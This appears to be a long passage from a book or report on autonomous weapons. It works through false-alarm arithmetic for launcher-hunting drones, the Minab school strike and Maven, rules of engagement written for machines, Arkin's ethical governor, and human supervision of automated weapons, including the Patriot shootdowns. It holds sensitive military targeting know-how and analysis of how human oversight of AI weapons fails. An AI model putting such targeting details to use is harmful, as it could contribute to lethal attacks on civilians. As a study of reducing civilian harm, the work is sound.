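Lewis thinks using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution if they turned out to misidentify civilians less often than soldiers do. He recommends that governments compare the two error rates. A commander would also need to know how rare real targets are, because the same error rate can produce a few wrong attacks in one place and dozens in another.

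### False alarms among 2,000 trucks

Suppose the commander's drones recognise 95 per cent of launchers and mistake 1 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. If they examine every truck once, they flag 19 of the 20 launchers and about 20 of the 2,000 civilian trucks. The software classifies almost 99 per cent of the trucks correctly, yet more than half of the 39 it flags are civilian.

At 0.5 bystander deaths per strike, 39 strikes would kill 19.5 bystanders. Misidentification would add 40 deaths, two in each of the 20 civilian trucks, for a total of 59.5. A commander who saw only the collateral damage estimate would not expect the deaths in the trucks, which are about two-thirds of the total.

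For 95 per cent of the flags to be right, only one of every 20 flagged trucks can be civilian. With 19 launchers flagged, that allows one false alarm among 2,000 civilian trucks, a rate of 0.05 per cent. The engineers would also have trouble verifying that rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it was no higher, they would have to run about 6,000 civilian trucks past the drones without a false alarm. Those trucks would need the same loads, tarpaulins and weather as the ones around the town.

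Searching a smaller area helps because launchers make up a larger share of the trucks there. The hills have 12 launchers and 300 civilian trucks, and the original software would flag about 11 of the launchers and three of the civilian trucks. About one flag in five would be wrong, instead of one in two.

Searching for longer increases the number of civilian trucks flagged by mistake. If each drone examined every civilian truck ten times, with a 1 per cent chance of error each time and independent mistakes, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, of them at least once, which is about 190 trucks. The true number would be lower, because some trucks look more like launchers than others and would account for many of the repeated mistakes. But an error rate that testers measured from single looks would still understate how many civilian trucks a drone would flag if it circled all day.

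A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it passes 10 per cent of the wrongly flagged trucks and 95 per cent of the launchers. That leaves two civilian trucks and 18 launchers, so about 10 per cent of the remaining flags are wrong. A heat camera that detects whether a launcher has recently fired might do this. A second program trained on the same photographs probably would not, because it would mistake the same loads of pipe for rockets. If the second check passed 90 per cent of the wrongly flagged trucks, 18 would remain alongside the 18 launchers, and half the flags would still be wrong.

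The expected deaths below include 0.5 bystanders per strike and two people in each civilian truck.

| Plan | Launchers attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Share of attacks on civilian trucks | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, 1% false alarms | 19 | 20 | 51% | 59.5 |
| Whole area, second check repeats most errors | 18 | 18 | 50% | 54 |
| Whole area, independent second check | 18 | 2 | 10% | 14 |
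| Hills only, no second check | 11 | 3 | 21% | 13 |
| Whole area, 0.05% false alarms | 19 | 1 | 5% | 12 |

None of these plans meets the commander's limit of 8. He can meet it by combining the independent check with the ban on attacks at the five most crowded places. Twenty strikes at 0.16 bystander deaths each, plus four people in two civilian trucks, come to about 7 expected deaths. The combined plan would cause some delay and miss two launchers.

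### Errors shared by a whole fleet

These averages don't show how far a single operation's result may differ from them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines "damage potential" as the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition supply, the people and objects around it, and how long the correction takes. Scharre argues that armies must add up the damage potential of all identical weapons in use at once, because a flaw in one is probably present in the rest.

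Eight American F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computers shut down. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. The testers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Having eight aircraft instead of one gave no protection, because all eight had the same fault and met the same conditions together.

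In the launcher example, if the drones' mistakes are independent, they will flag between 10 and 30 civilian trucks in about 98 operations out of 100. But suppose all their mistakes come from one flaw, misreading irrigation pipes as rockets. In nine operations out of ten, nobody is moving pipes and the drones make no mistakes. In the tenth, it is planting season and they flag 200 civilian trucks. The average is still 20 per operation, but the army could complete several operations without a mistake and then kill up to 400 people in one morning.

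A limit on expected deaths doesn't distinguish between these two forces, although the second is far more dangerous to the campaign. The commander also needs to know the worst result that one shared flaw could produce. With the earlier limit of four attacks before a human review, that result would be eight deaths in misidentified trucks.

A drone's confidence score is a poor safeguard. Scharre describes experiments in which image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but high confidence may still mean only that a load of pipe resembles the rockets in the training pictures.

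The commander could give half the drones software from another supplier and hold fire when the two programs disagree. That might expose the trouble with pipes, unless both suppliers had trained their software on similar pictures. One advantage of identical software is that engineers can correct a fault in every drone at once. But they have to find the fault first, and drones out of contact won't receive the correction until they return.

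Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works well under most conditions and asks what happens when it fails. He gives no measured failure rates, so a commander can't use his work to estimate how likely weapons are to fail in the same way. People can also make the same error, especially if they all rely on the same record.

### The school in Minab

The American attack on the elementary school in Minab, which resulted from an outdated target record, took place on a school day during Ramadan. Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*, summarising Associated Press reporting, says that teachers heard of strikes elsewhere and phoned parents to come and fetch their children. Missiles hit the school and the adjoining Revolutionary Guard base minutes later.

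Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 168, and in all of them most were children. Airwars identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission cited a local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Iranian state media gave 168, which also appears in Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*. Nobody has published a complete, verified list of names.

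The physical evidence points to misidentification. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) found that guided weapons had directly hit separate buildings across the compound, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The school also had its own street entrance. Amnesty International counted 12 other damaged structures in the adjacent base. A correct record of the school would have taken it off the target list, and should also have warned analysts that a school stood beside the other buildings they meant to hit.

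Several people had recorded that the building was a school, or had the chance to. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American official told the Associated Press that internal military records had identified the building as a school years earlier, but that nobody had properly integrated this into the targeting systems. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again after 2019 without correcting the main database.

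Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) makes a more damaging claim, which it attributes to CNN, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their information on Iranian targets was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, better warnings alone would not have prevented the children's deaths.

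It remains unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, somebody failed to compare the list with the targets or ignored the result. If it wasn't, the list was missing a school that had operated openly for years, and a planner who checked the list would have found nothing wrong. The Pentagon would have to fix its procedure in the first case and its data in the second.

Staff cuts also removed a possible safeguard. Officials told Bloomberg, in an investigation the Los Angeles Times also published, that Hegseth's department had cut several teams working on civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at CENTCOM, the command that carried out the attack, shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have found the mistake.

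The United Nations mission concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman who dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and accused Iran of being the only side to have committed war crimes. The Pentagon's own findings are still secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest, and news searches in November found no release.

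No published evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school or that Maven, the targeting software, malfunctioned. Planners entered the outdated record into Maven with other possible targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. It isn't clear how much the recommendation depended on the software's ranking and how much on the planners. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

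AI may still have contributed. The anonymous officials say some staff trusted Maven to catch outdated records. They also say there was too little time to finalise targets because the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, although Maven made preparing target lists much faster. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. At Minab, whoever approved the strike apparently had the same wrong record as the software.

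Petraeus, McChrystal's successor in Afghanistan, believes that a human made the decision to attack the building with AI's help. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, he also argues for machines that make decisions under very specific criteria written by people. Specific criteria would not have helped here, because the database's label for the building, "Revolutionary Guard naval facility", was specific but wrong. An autonomous weapon with the same database would have attacked the same building, unless its designers had also made it look for signs such as a football pitch and children, and stop if it found them.

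### AI as an aid to avoiding harm

Software can search for such signs before an attack. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions or reasons to drop it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but no outsider has published a test of how many they miss.

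False alarms do much less harm in this work because each one only takes up an analyst's time. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten outdated records, and the software catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. Analysts then have about 59 records to review, about 50 of them correct. At half an hour each, ten analysts could clear them in about three hours. The same error rate would be disastrous in a recogniser on an armed drone. One outdated record would still get through, so the absence of a warning should not count as proof that a target is military.

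Palantir has also demonstrated a tool that searches within a chosen distance of a target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the no-strike list, and commanders can add other data. The company's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the list can be out of date, so they see value in adding mobile phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. They also say the software can detect people who are in an area only briefly, which would address one gap in the standard estimate.

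These claims come from the seller, and the extra data have gaps. Young children rarely carry phones. Iran shut down its internet during the war, which would have cut off many of the photographs and messages that such a tool needs. An analyst who sees no phones in a building because the network is down may conclude that the building is empty. The tool would be safer if it could add reasons to hold fire but could not cancel a warning from another source.

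Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, suggests using AI to predict how a weapon would damage essential infrastructure, given the local terrain and building materials. She also sees a tension between AI's speed and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target. Minab supports her concern. Automation saved the planners hours, but apparently nobody used that time to check whether the building was still a base.

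David Deptula, a retired air force general, supports such tools for small wars but thinks they would be of no use in a war with China, where there would be thousands of targets a day and command posts would be buried far from civilians. A defence official told the same magazine that speed puts civilians at much higher risk and that even a small reduction in harm would be worthwhile. Deptula may be right about buried command posts, but a state's other military sites can be close to civilians, as with the naval compound at Minab, which had a school next to it. A large number of targets also makes automatic checks more useful, since people can't review thousands of records in a day.

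CENTCOM has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the software checks a building's use against additional data. Some officials and experts warned privately that the chances of another such strike were still high.

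The commander of the launcher operation could use AI in the same way, by giving his drones a separate program that looks for passengers, livestock or furniture on a truck and cancels the attack if it finds them. The program's mistakes would let some launchers escape. The enemy would also soon learn to put livestock and furniture on its launchers, so the program would protect drivers best in the first days of the operation.

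## Writing rules of engagement for machines

In the launcher example, the plan that met the commander's limit, with about 7 expected civilian deaths, works only if every drone avoids the five most crowded places and attacks no truck that fails the second check. The commander has to turn his rules of engagement into conditions that software can test, because he can't brief drones as he would a platoon. Some of the rules have no reliable equivalent in software.

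### What soldiers' rules contain

American forces follow standing rules of engagement that date from 2005, and commanders add rules for each mission. The Department of Defense (2023) has released a censored copy of the standing rules. Junior officers seldom see the full rules for a mission, and soldiers get a short version, often on a pocket card.

Several rules concern the reason for firing. Soldiers may respond in self-defence to a hostile act or to hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on American forces or on other people or property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. If a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything, unless those members are surrendering or too sick or badly wounded to fight. Soldiers also need positive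 identification, which American rules-of-engagement cards for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one.

Other rules control how freely a unit may fire. Air-defence units have a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. Senior commanders also withhold some decisions from subordinates, so certain weapons and tactics need approval from the regional commander or the defence secretary.

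These rules omit a great deal. An American commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, advises them to keep tactics, safety procedures and long restatements of the law out of the rules of engagement. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, called the subject "a matter of training, not lawyering". Soldiers learn to apply the rules in exercises, such as a roadblock where role players grow increasingly agitated and then start shooting.

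A drone has no such background to fill gaps in its rules, so the rules have to list what it may attack and forbid everything else instead.

### Which rules a machine can check

A drone can check some rules directly. It can compare its position with a boundary, read a clock, confirm which munition it carries and measure the distance to every place on the no-strike list. These checks can fail if the data are wrong, for example if an enemy jams satellite navigation or the list omits a school. The handbook suggests printing new cards in another colour and destroying the old ones when the rules change. Nobody can collect the old rules from a drone that is out of contact, so its copy needs an expiry time.

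For other rules, the drone must rely on an unreliable sign. A hostile act may appear on its camera as a flash on the ground, which could come from a rocket, a welder's torch or a rifle. In July 2002 an American gunship killed dozens of people in Uruzgan province. Survivors said that guests at a wedding party had been firing into the air, while American investigators maintained that the aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire. The crew could at least discuss what they were seeing, but a drone with a rule that treats a flash as a hostile act would attack without any such discussion.

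Positive identification also depends on indirect signs. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) explains that an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensor data meet set conditions. The data can meet every condition even when the attack is wrong. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, gave an example in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). A radar-seeking missile will home in on an enemy radar even if the radar is on a school roof.

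Weapons control status causes a similar problem. Under "weapons tight," drones may fire only at targets identified as hostile, so civilians' safety depends on the drones' recognition software. "Weapons free" lets drones fire at anything not identified as friendly. This would be disastrous around the town, because nothing identifies the 2,000 civilian trucks as friendly and the drones could attack all of them.

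The remaining rules need a person to apply them. The standing rules state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers at a checkpoint can use signs, lights and barriers to slow a car down and learn something from how the driver responds. A drone could fly low over a truck to test the driver's response, but a driver who speeds up may be an enemy or a frightened farmer.

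Surrender is just as hard to define. Engineers could program a drone to recognise raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by walking away from a vehicle or waving a shirt, and a badly wounded man may do nothing. Whether to wait depends on facts outside the camera's view, such as when the market closes or whether the town council is about to persuade a launcher crew to leave.

### A human decision that went wrong

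Leaving such decisions to a person does not make them safe, as Ramos knows from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of American Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

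The victims were soldiers on his own side, but the same kind of mistake kills civilians. Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story only partly supports this conclusion, because an experienced officer with several sources of information made the wrong decision. A machine programmed to fire when three sources agreed would have made the same mistake.

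The three sources may also have been less independent than they seemed. The intercepts showed that the enemy was near, which could have made the snipers and machine-gunners more likely to see any movement as hostile. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. If the army had known where all its own men were, for instance, a program could have compared their positions with the target's. That suggests dividing the work so that a person judges intent and the machine can only point out contradictions.

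If a drone has lost contact, no person can make judgments for it. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), an American colonel's study for the Army War College, would then permit only limited responses that people had programmed in advance under strict conditions. When the drone would have to judge intent or surrender, the only safe response to program is to hold fire.

### Self-defence for a machine that can be lost

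The American standing rules give a unit commander the right and the obligation to defend his unit. They also count an attack on designated property as a hostile act, so an army could read them as allowing an armed drone to fire back at anyone who shoots at it. Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense* called for recalibrating the standing rules on the use of force, which were written with human forces in mind.

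Soldiers may fire on incomplete evidence because they could die while waiting for more, but that reason does not apply to a drone. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that armed Ukrainian ground robots, which operators controlled from safe places, held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. "Robots do not bleed," a Ukrainian commander said. American practice already treats property differently from people. In most operations short of war, soldiers may not use deadly force to protect property that the mission does not depend on, such as ration packs.

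Bell's history of submarine warfare shows how a weapon's vulnerability can wear down a rule that protects civilians. At the start of the First World War, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to destroy. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. Three months later a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 civilians. Germany limited the practice for a time but resumed it in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war. Unlike those submarines, a drone has no crew, so it can follow a rule that exposes it to attack without risking lives on its own side.

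In the launcher example, suppose people on the ground shoot at the drones ten times. If the drones fired back every time and killed two civilians in one case out of five, four civilians would die, which is half the commander's limit for the whole operation. He would do better to forbid return fire and have the drones climb or leave, accepting that some may be lost.

The enemy would soon learn that it could shoot at the drones without risk. Each drone it shot down might let a launcher survive to fire on the supply road. But the army can still send a piloted drone against an anti-aircraft gun, in a separate attack that a person has approved.

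A machine that protects people is a different case. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships, shoots down incoming missiles that could kill the crew, and few civilian objects look like an incoming missile. A drone escorting a supply convoy would also protect people, but it might again have only a flash as evidence of an attack. An officer in the convoy could better judge whether the convoy is under attack and where the fire is coming from.

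### The mission order as part of the rules

The handbook tells lawyers to leave strategy out of the rules of engagement because the commander can explain it to soldiers in the battle order and in person. A platoon leader who has heard the commander explain why the town matters may let a launcher escape rather than fire at it near a queue of people, even if the rules allow the shot. But a drone ordered to "destroy all launchers" will attack whenever its rules permit.

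The order also helps determine what the drone attacks. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process of several stages in which people narrow down the possible targets by operational and legal criteria. He argues that even with a truly autonomous weapon, machines don't do all of the selecting. The stored description of a launcher, the search area and the order of priority are part of this process, so the officers and lawyers who review the rules of engagement need to review all three as well.

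A good order also states when to stop. The commander could end the search once no rocket has hit the road for three days, even if some launchers are still missing. Without such a condition, the drones would keep examining civilian trucks, and making errors, while looking for launchers that might already have left.

### Counting the wrong thing

In Vietnam the American army had no moving front line to show its progress, so it counted enemy dead. Officers were under pressure to report high numbers, and soldiers had little reason to ask whether a dead villager had been a fighter.

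Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, is the most notorious case. Between December 1968 and May 1969 the Ninth Infantry Division, whose commander Julian Ewell pressed his officers hard for body counts, reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but captured only about 750 weapons, roughly one for every 15 reported kills. The division said that many guerrillas carried no weapons and that aircraft had killed many others at night. Kevin Buckley, who investigated the operation for *Newsweek*, reported in 1972 that perhaps 5,000 of the dead were civilians. A confidential army study that year estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The generals should have taken the shortage of captured weapons as a warning much earlier.

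Commanders in Afghanistan also tended to measure whatever they could write down, according to ChinaTalk's *GWOT at 25 with Wesley Morgan* (2026), an interview with a journalist who spent time with several battalions there.

Autonomous drones could produce a false count without anyone lying. If the commander's drones searched the whole area without a second check, they would attack 19 launchers and 20 civilian trucks. Their software would have labelled each truck a launcher, so if every attack succeeded, the force would report 39 launchers destroyed, although the enemy had only 20. Under the plan that met the commander's limit, the force would report 20, of which 18 were real. An officer who compared the two reports would prefer the first plan, even though it has 59.5 expected deaths and the second has about 7. Engineers who adjusted the software to raise the count would make it label even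 more civilian trucks as launchers.

A measure based on the campaign aim would be better, such as the number of days each week on which convoys use the road without rocket damage. That number may look good for a while as the town turns against the commander, so he also needs to know what share of the launchers his army finds were first reported by residents. By the earlier figures, that share would be about three in four while the town cooperates and one in four if it is angry. He should also track civilian deaths, using hospital records and residents' accounts as well as the drones' video. The number of launchers destroyed is still useful if someone has confirmed each one from wreckage or other independent evidence.

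### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the first detailed design for building rules of engagement into a weapon. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is a separate module between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first working program that reasoned about ethics.

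The governor first checks the robot's confidence in its identification of the target. If that confidence is below a minimum that planners set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better view. The governor then turns the robot's information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".

Next the governor compares those statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them requires permission from two people. Others come from the rules for the particular mission. If the attack would break any prohibition, the governor blocks it and reports the reason. Otherwise, the robot may fire only if the governor finds a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. This is much stricter than the rules for American soldiers, which allow whatever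 nobody has restricted.

Finally, the governor tries different weapons and release points to find the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then checks the expected harm against a limit based on the target's military importance, which people have rated from 1 to 5 in a table. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, and only 5 allows a high level. If no combination stays within the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

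Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation of an armed drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cultural sites, including the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

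The simulation showed that a program could apply written rules in the right order if it had the right facts. The team assumed that targets were identified accurately, so the simulation did not test how often a real drone would get the facts right. The weapon effects and the table of acceptable harm were also hypothetical.

The table leaves the hardest part of proportionality to people, who have to decide beforehand that a convoy is worth a 2 and what "low" damage means. A launcher's value may change during the night as convoys start or stop using the road, but its rating will stay the same unless someone updates it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, concluded that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate.

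*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the American army, also describes a program that advised operators about their responsibility before a mission and another that changed the robot's behaviour according to a simulated feeling of guilt. Arkin had been cautious about the project from the start, calling his first steps "very preliminary" in an earlier report quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

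Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", and that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use the design. No army is publicly known to have put the governor into a weapon. Other researchers have adapted the idea, in one case to monitor how a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease treat each other. Others have used mathematical methods to check whether an autonomous aircraft's plans would follow ethical rules.

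### Rules that depend on perception

A governor applies its rules to whatever the sensors and recognition software report. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a war robot classifies a situation correctly before it applies the rules. Arkin's program includes an instruction to have friendly forces capture an enemy who has surrendered, but relies on something else to recognise the surrender. In the launcher example, even a governor that applied its rules perfectly would approve attacks on the 20 civilian trucks that the software had mislabelled as launchers, except any in a forbidden place.

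Arkin replies that a robot is free to hold fire when it is uncertain. He also argues that robots need not be perfect to do better than frightened or angry soldiers. Even the 2024 critique accepts that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. But recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, and Arkin's simulation provides no error rates to compare with those of soldiers.

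Robots that behave more ethically than soldiers may still not satisfy the public. In Arkin's online survey, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figure may not represent wider opinion.

Limits on area, time and number of attacks still apply when a drone mistakes pipes for rockets. The commander can therefore rely on them to cap the harm, and use the drone's target recognition to reduce it further.

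### Rules for the launcher operation

The commander decides to use autonomous drones only in the hills and to leave the eight launchers outside them to piloted drones. If the autonomous drones examine each truck in the hills once, then at the earlier error rates they would attack about 11 launchers and an average of 0.3 civilian trucks. Assuming 0.16 bystander deaths per strike and two people in each civilian truck, about 2.4 civilian deaths are expected, which leaves most of his limit of 8 for the piloted drones. Because four autonomous drones fly at a time and each attacks once, he needs to launch at least three groups.

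A drone holds fire whenever there is doubt. The military drawback is that an enemy can keep it from attacking at all by jamming its navigation. The commander accepts that some launchers will escape this way.

| Rule | Reason | When unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside the hills boundary. | 85 per cent of the civilian trucks are outside it. | A drone that can't confirm its position disarms itself. |
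| Attack only between 2 and 4.30 a.m. | The curfew keeps most drivers at home. | If the clock fails, the drone disarms itself. |
| Keep the blast away from protected and crowded places. | One bad strike there could turn the town against the army. | The drone treats a doubtful place as protected. |
| Attack a truck only if its shape and its heat both match a launcher that has recently fired. | The second check removes most false alarms. | The drone records the truck's position for a person to examine. |
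| Never aim at people. If anyone is outside the truck, wait until they are beyond the blast. | The drone can't recognise every surrender or tell crew from passers-by. | The drone treats any warm shape as a person and leaves if it is still there at 4.30. |
| Never fire to protect the drone. | The army can replace it, and a flash doesn't show who fired. | The drone climbs away or accepts its loss. |
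| Launch four drones with one attack each, then wait for a human review. | A shared fault can then kill at most eight people in misidentified trucks. | A drone that may have missed does not attack again. |
| Leave all other attacks to a person, including any to protect soldiers. | They depend on intent, or on what the campaign needs that day. | No answer means no attack. |
| Load new rules before each launch, and let them expire at 4.30. | Nobody can correct the rules of a drone that is out of contact. | A drone without a valid date does not take off. |
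| Accept a return without an attack as a normal result. | The aim is to keep the road open with the town's help. | Staff count a launcher as destroyed only after independent confirmation. |

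## Supervising an autonomous force during an operation

The commander's rules let his drones attack on their own in the hills but require a person to decide on every other attack. To control the operation rather than just watch it, that person needs time to study each target, a radio link to the drones and enough colleagues to share the work.

### Three arrangements

A commander can have a person approve each attack. The drone finds a truck that looks like a launcher, sends a picture and waits, and if nobody answers, it does not attack. The commander can instead give a person a veto, so that the drone announces each attack and carries it out unless someone stops it. A third option is to set limits beforehand and release the force to act within them, as the commander does in the hills.

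Specialists describe these arrangements as having a human in, on or out of the loop, but companies use the terms loosely. Raytheon has described its Patriot air-defence missile system as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but a person who can only override the system is on the loop.

| Arrangement | Time | Communications | Staff | How it fails |
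|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | The target must stay put while someone examines it. | Pictures must reach the supervisor, and his answer must reach the drone. | Enough people for the busiest hour | Targets escape, or tired people approve everything. |
| A person watches and can veto | The supervisor must notice a mistake and react before the weapon fires. | The link must work all the time. | Enough people to follow every drone at once | The weapon attacks because nobody objected in time. |
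| People set limits and release the force | Planning takes time, but the attack needs none. | None during the attack | Planners beforehand and reviewers afterwards | Conditions change or the limits were wrong, and nobody can step in. |

If the operator is busy or cut off, a drone that needs his approval will not attack a truck, but a drone that attacks unless he vetoes it will. The two arrangements can look identical because the same person sits at the same screen in both.

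Some defences have to fire faster than people can approve each shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he accepts that a Patriot unit facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high degree of automation for this reason. An attack on a launcher parked under a tarpaulin usually leaves the commander more time. ARI, an American AI policy group, quotes Scharre's point that in many cases a person could authorise each target with little delay, because they would not have to steer the weapon.

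### Thirty flags in an hour

Suppose the commander has too few piloted drones to find the eight launchers outside the hills. He considers sending his other drones to search the whole area, with one supervisor to check what they find. With the original software and no second check, the drones would send the supervisor 30 flags in one hour. By the earlier error rates, about 15 would be launchers and 15 would be civilian trucks. The supervisor needs four minutes per flag to check the truck's load, where it has been and who is nearby, so the flags from that one hour would take two hours to check.

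If he takes the full four minutes each time, he checks 15 flags and leaves 15 unchecked. Under approval, the drones don't attack the unchecked trucks, and seven or eight launchers may get away. Under veto, they attack all 15, including seven or eight civilian trucks with about 15 people in them, nearly twice the limit for the whole operation.

He could instead spend two minutes checking each of the 30 flags. Suppose a four-minute check catches nine out of ten civilian trucks and a two-minute check catches six out of ten. He would then miss six of the 15 civilian trucks, and 12 people would die in them, though every attack would be logged as reviewed by a person.

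The commander could slow the force by launching fewer drones at a time. At 15 flags an hour, checks would fill all of the supervisor's time, but flags come in bursts, and a supervisor with no spare time never catches up after one. If flags arrive at random, the average wait before a check starts is r × s ÷ [2(1 − r)], where s is the length of a check and r is the share of his time that checks take up. At 14 flags an hour, r is 0.93 and the average wait would eventually reach 28 minutes. At ten an hour, r is 0.67 and the average wait is only four minutes. A launcher that has just fired is much more likely to still be there after four minutes than after 28. But at ten an hour, 30 flags would take three hours, longer than the two and a half hours the rules allow for attacks during the curfew.

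He could also add staff. Two supervisors could barely manage 30 flags an hour, while three would each be busy for 40 minutes of every hour. Filling three seats around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes nine people, plus cover for illness and leave. Extra supervisors also don't provide extra evidence. If all three see the same blurred picture of pipes under a tarpaulin, they may all mistake the pipes for a launcher.

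If the drones refer only doubtful cases to the supervisor, he cannot catch the errors the software makes with high confidence. Suppose the software rates 20 flags as high confidence and ten as low, and nine of the 15 civilian trucks are among the ten. The supervisor can check those ten flags in 40 minutes and will catch about eight of the nine trucks. But the drones attack the six civilian trucks among the high-confidence flags, whose loads the software has misread, and 12 people die in them. He could use his remaining 20 minutes to check five of the high-confidence flags, chosen at random, before releasing any. With six errors among the 20, his sample would include at least one about 87 per cent of the time, and finding one would be a good reason to release none of them.

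A better plan is to let software reject flags but never approve them. The independent second check from the earlier estimate would cut the 30 flags to about 16, of which one or two would be civilian trucks. It would also reject about one real launcher. One supervisor could examine the remaining 16 flags in just over an hour. The commander adopts this plan outside the hills, with a person approving each attack.

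### The Patriot shootdowns

Even with enough time, a supervisor may approve whatever the machine proposes or misunderstand what it is about to do. Both problems contributed to accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the Patriot missile system, which in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it.

Hawley explains that the designers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, people would have tolerated a high risk of error. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and it is more likely to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but became confident in it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

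In 2003 American Patriot units attacked 11 targets identified as missiles. Nine were missiles, but the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and the three men aboard them died. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

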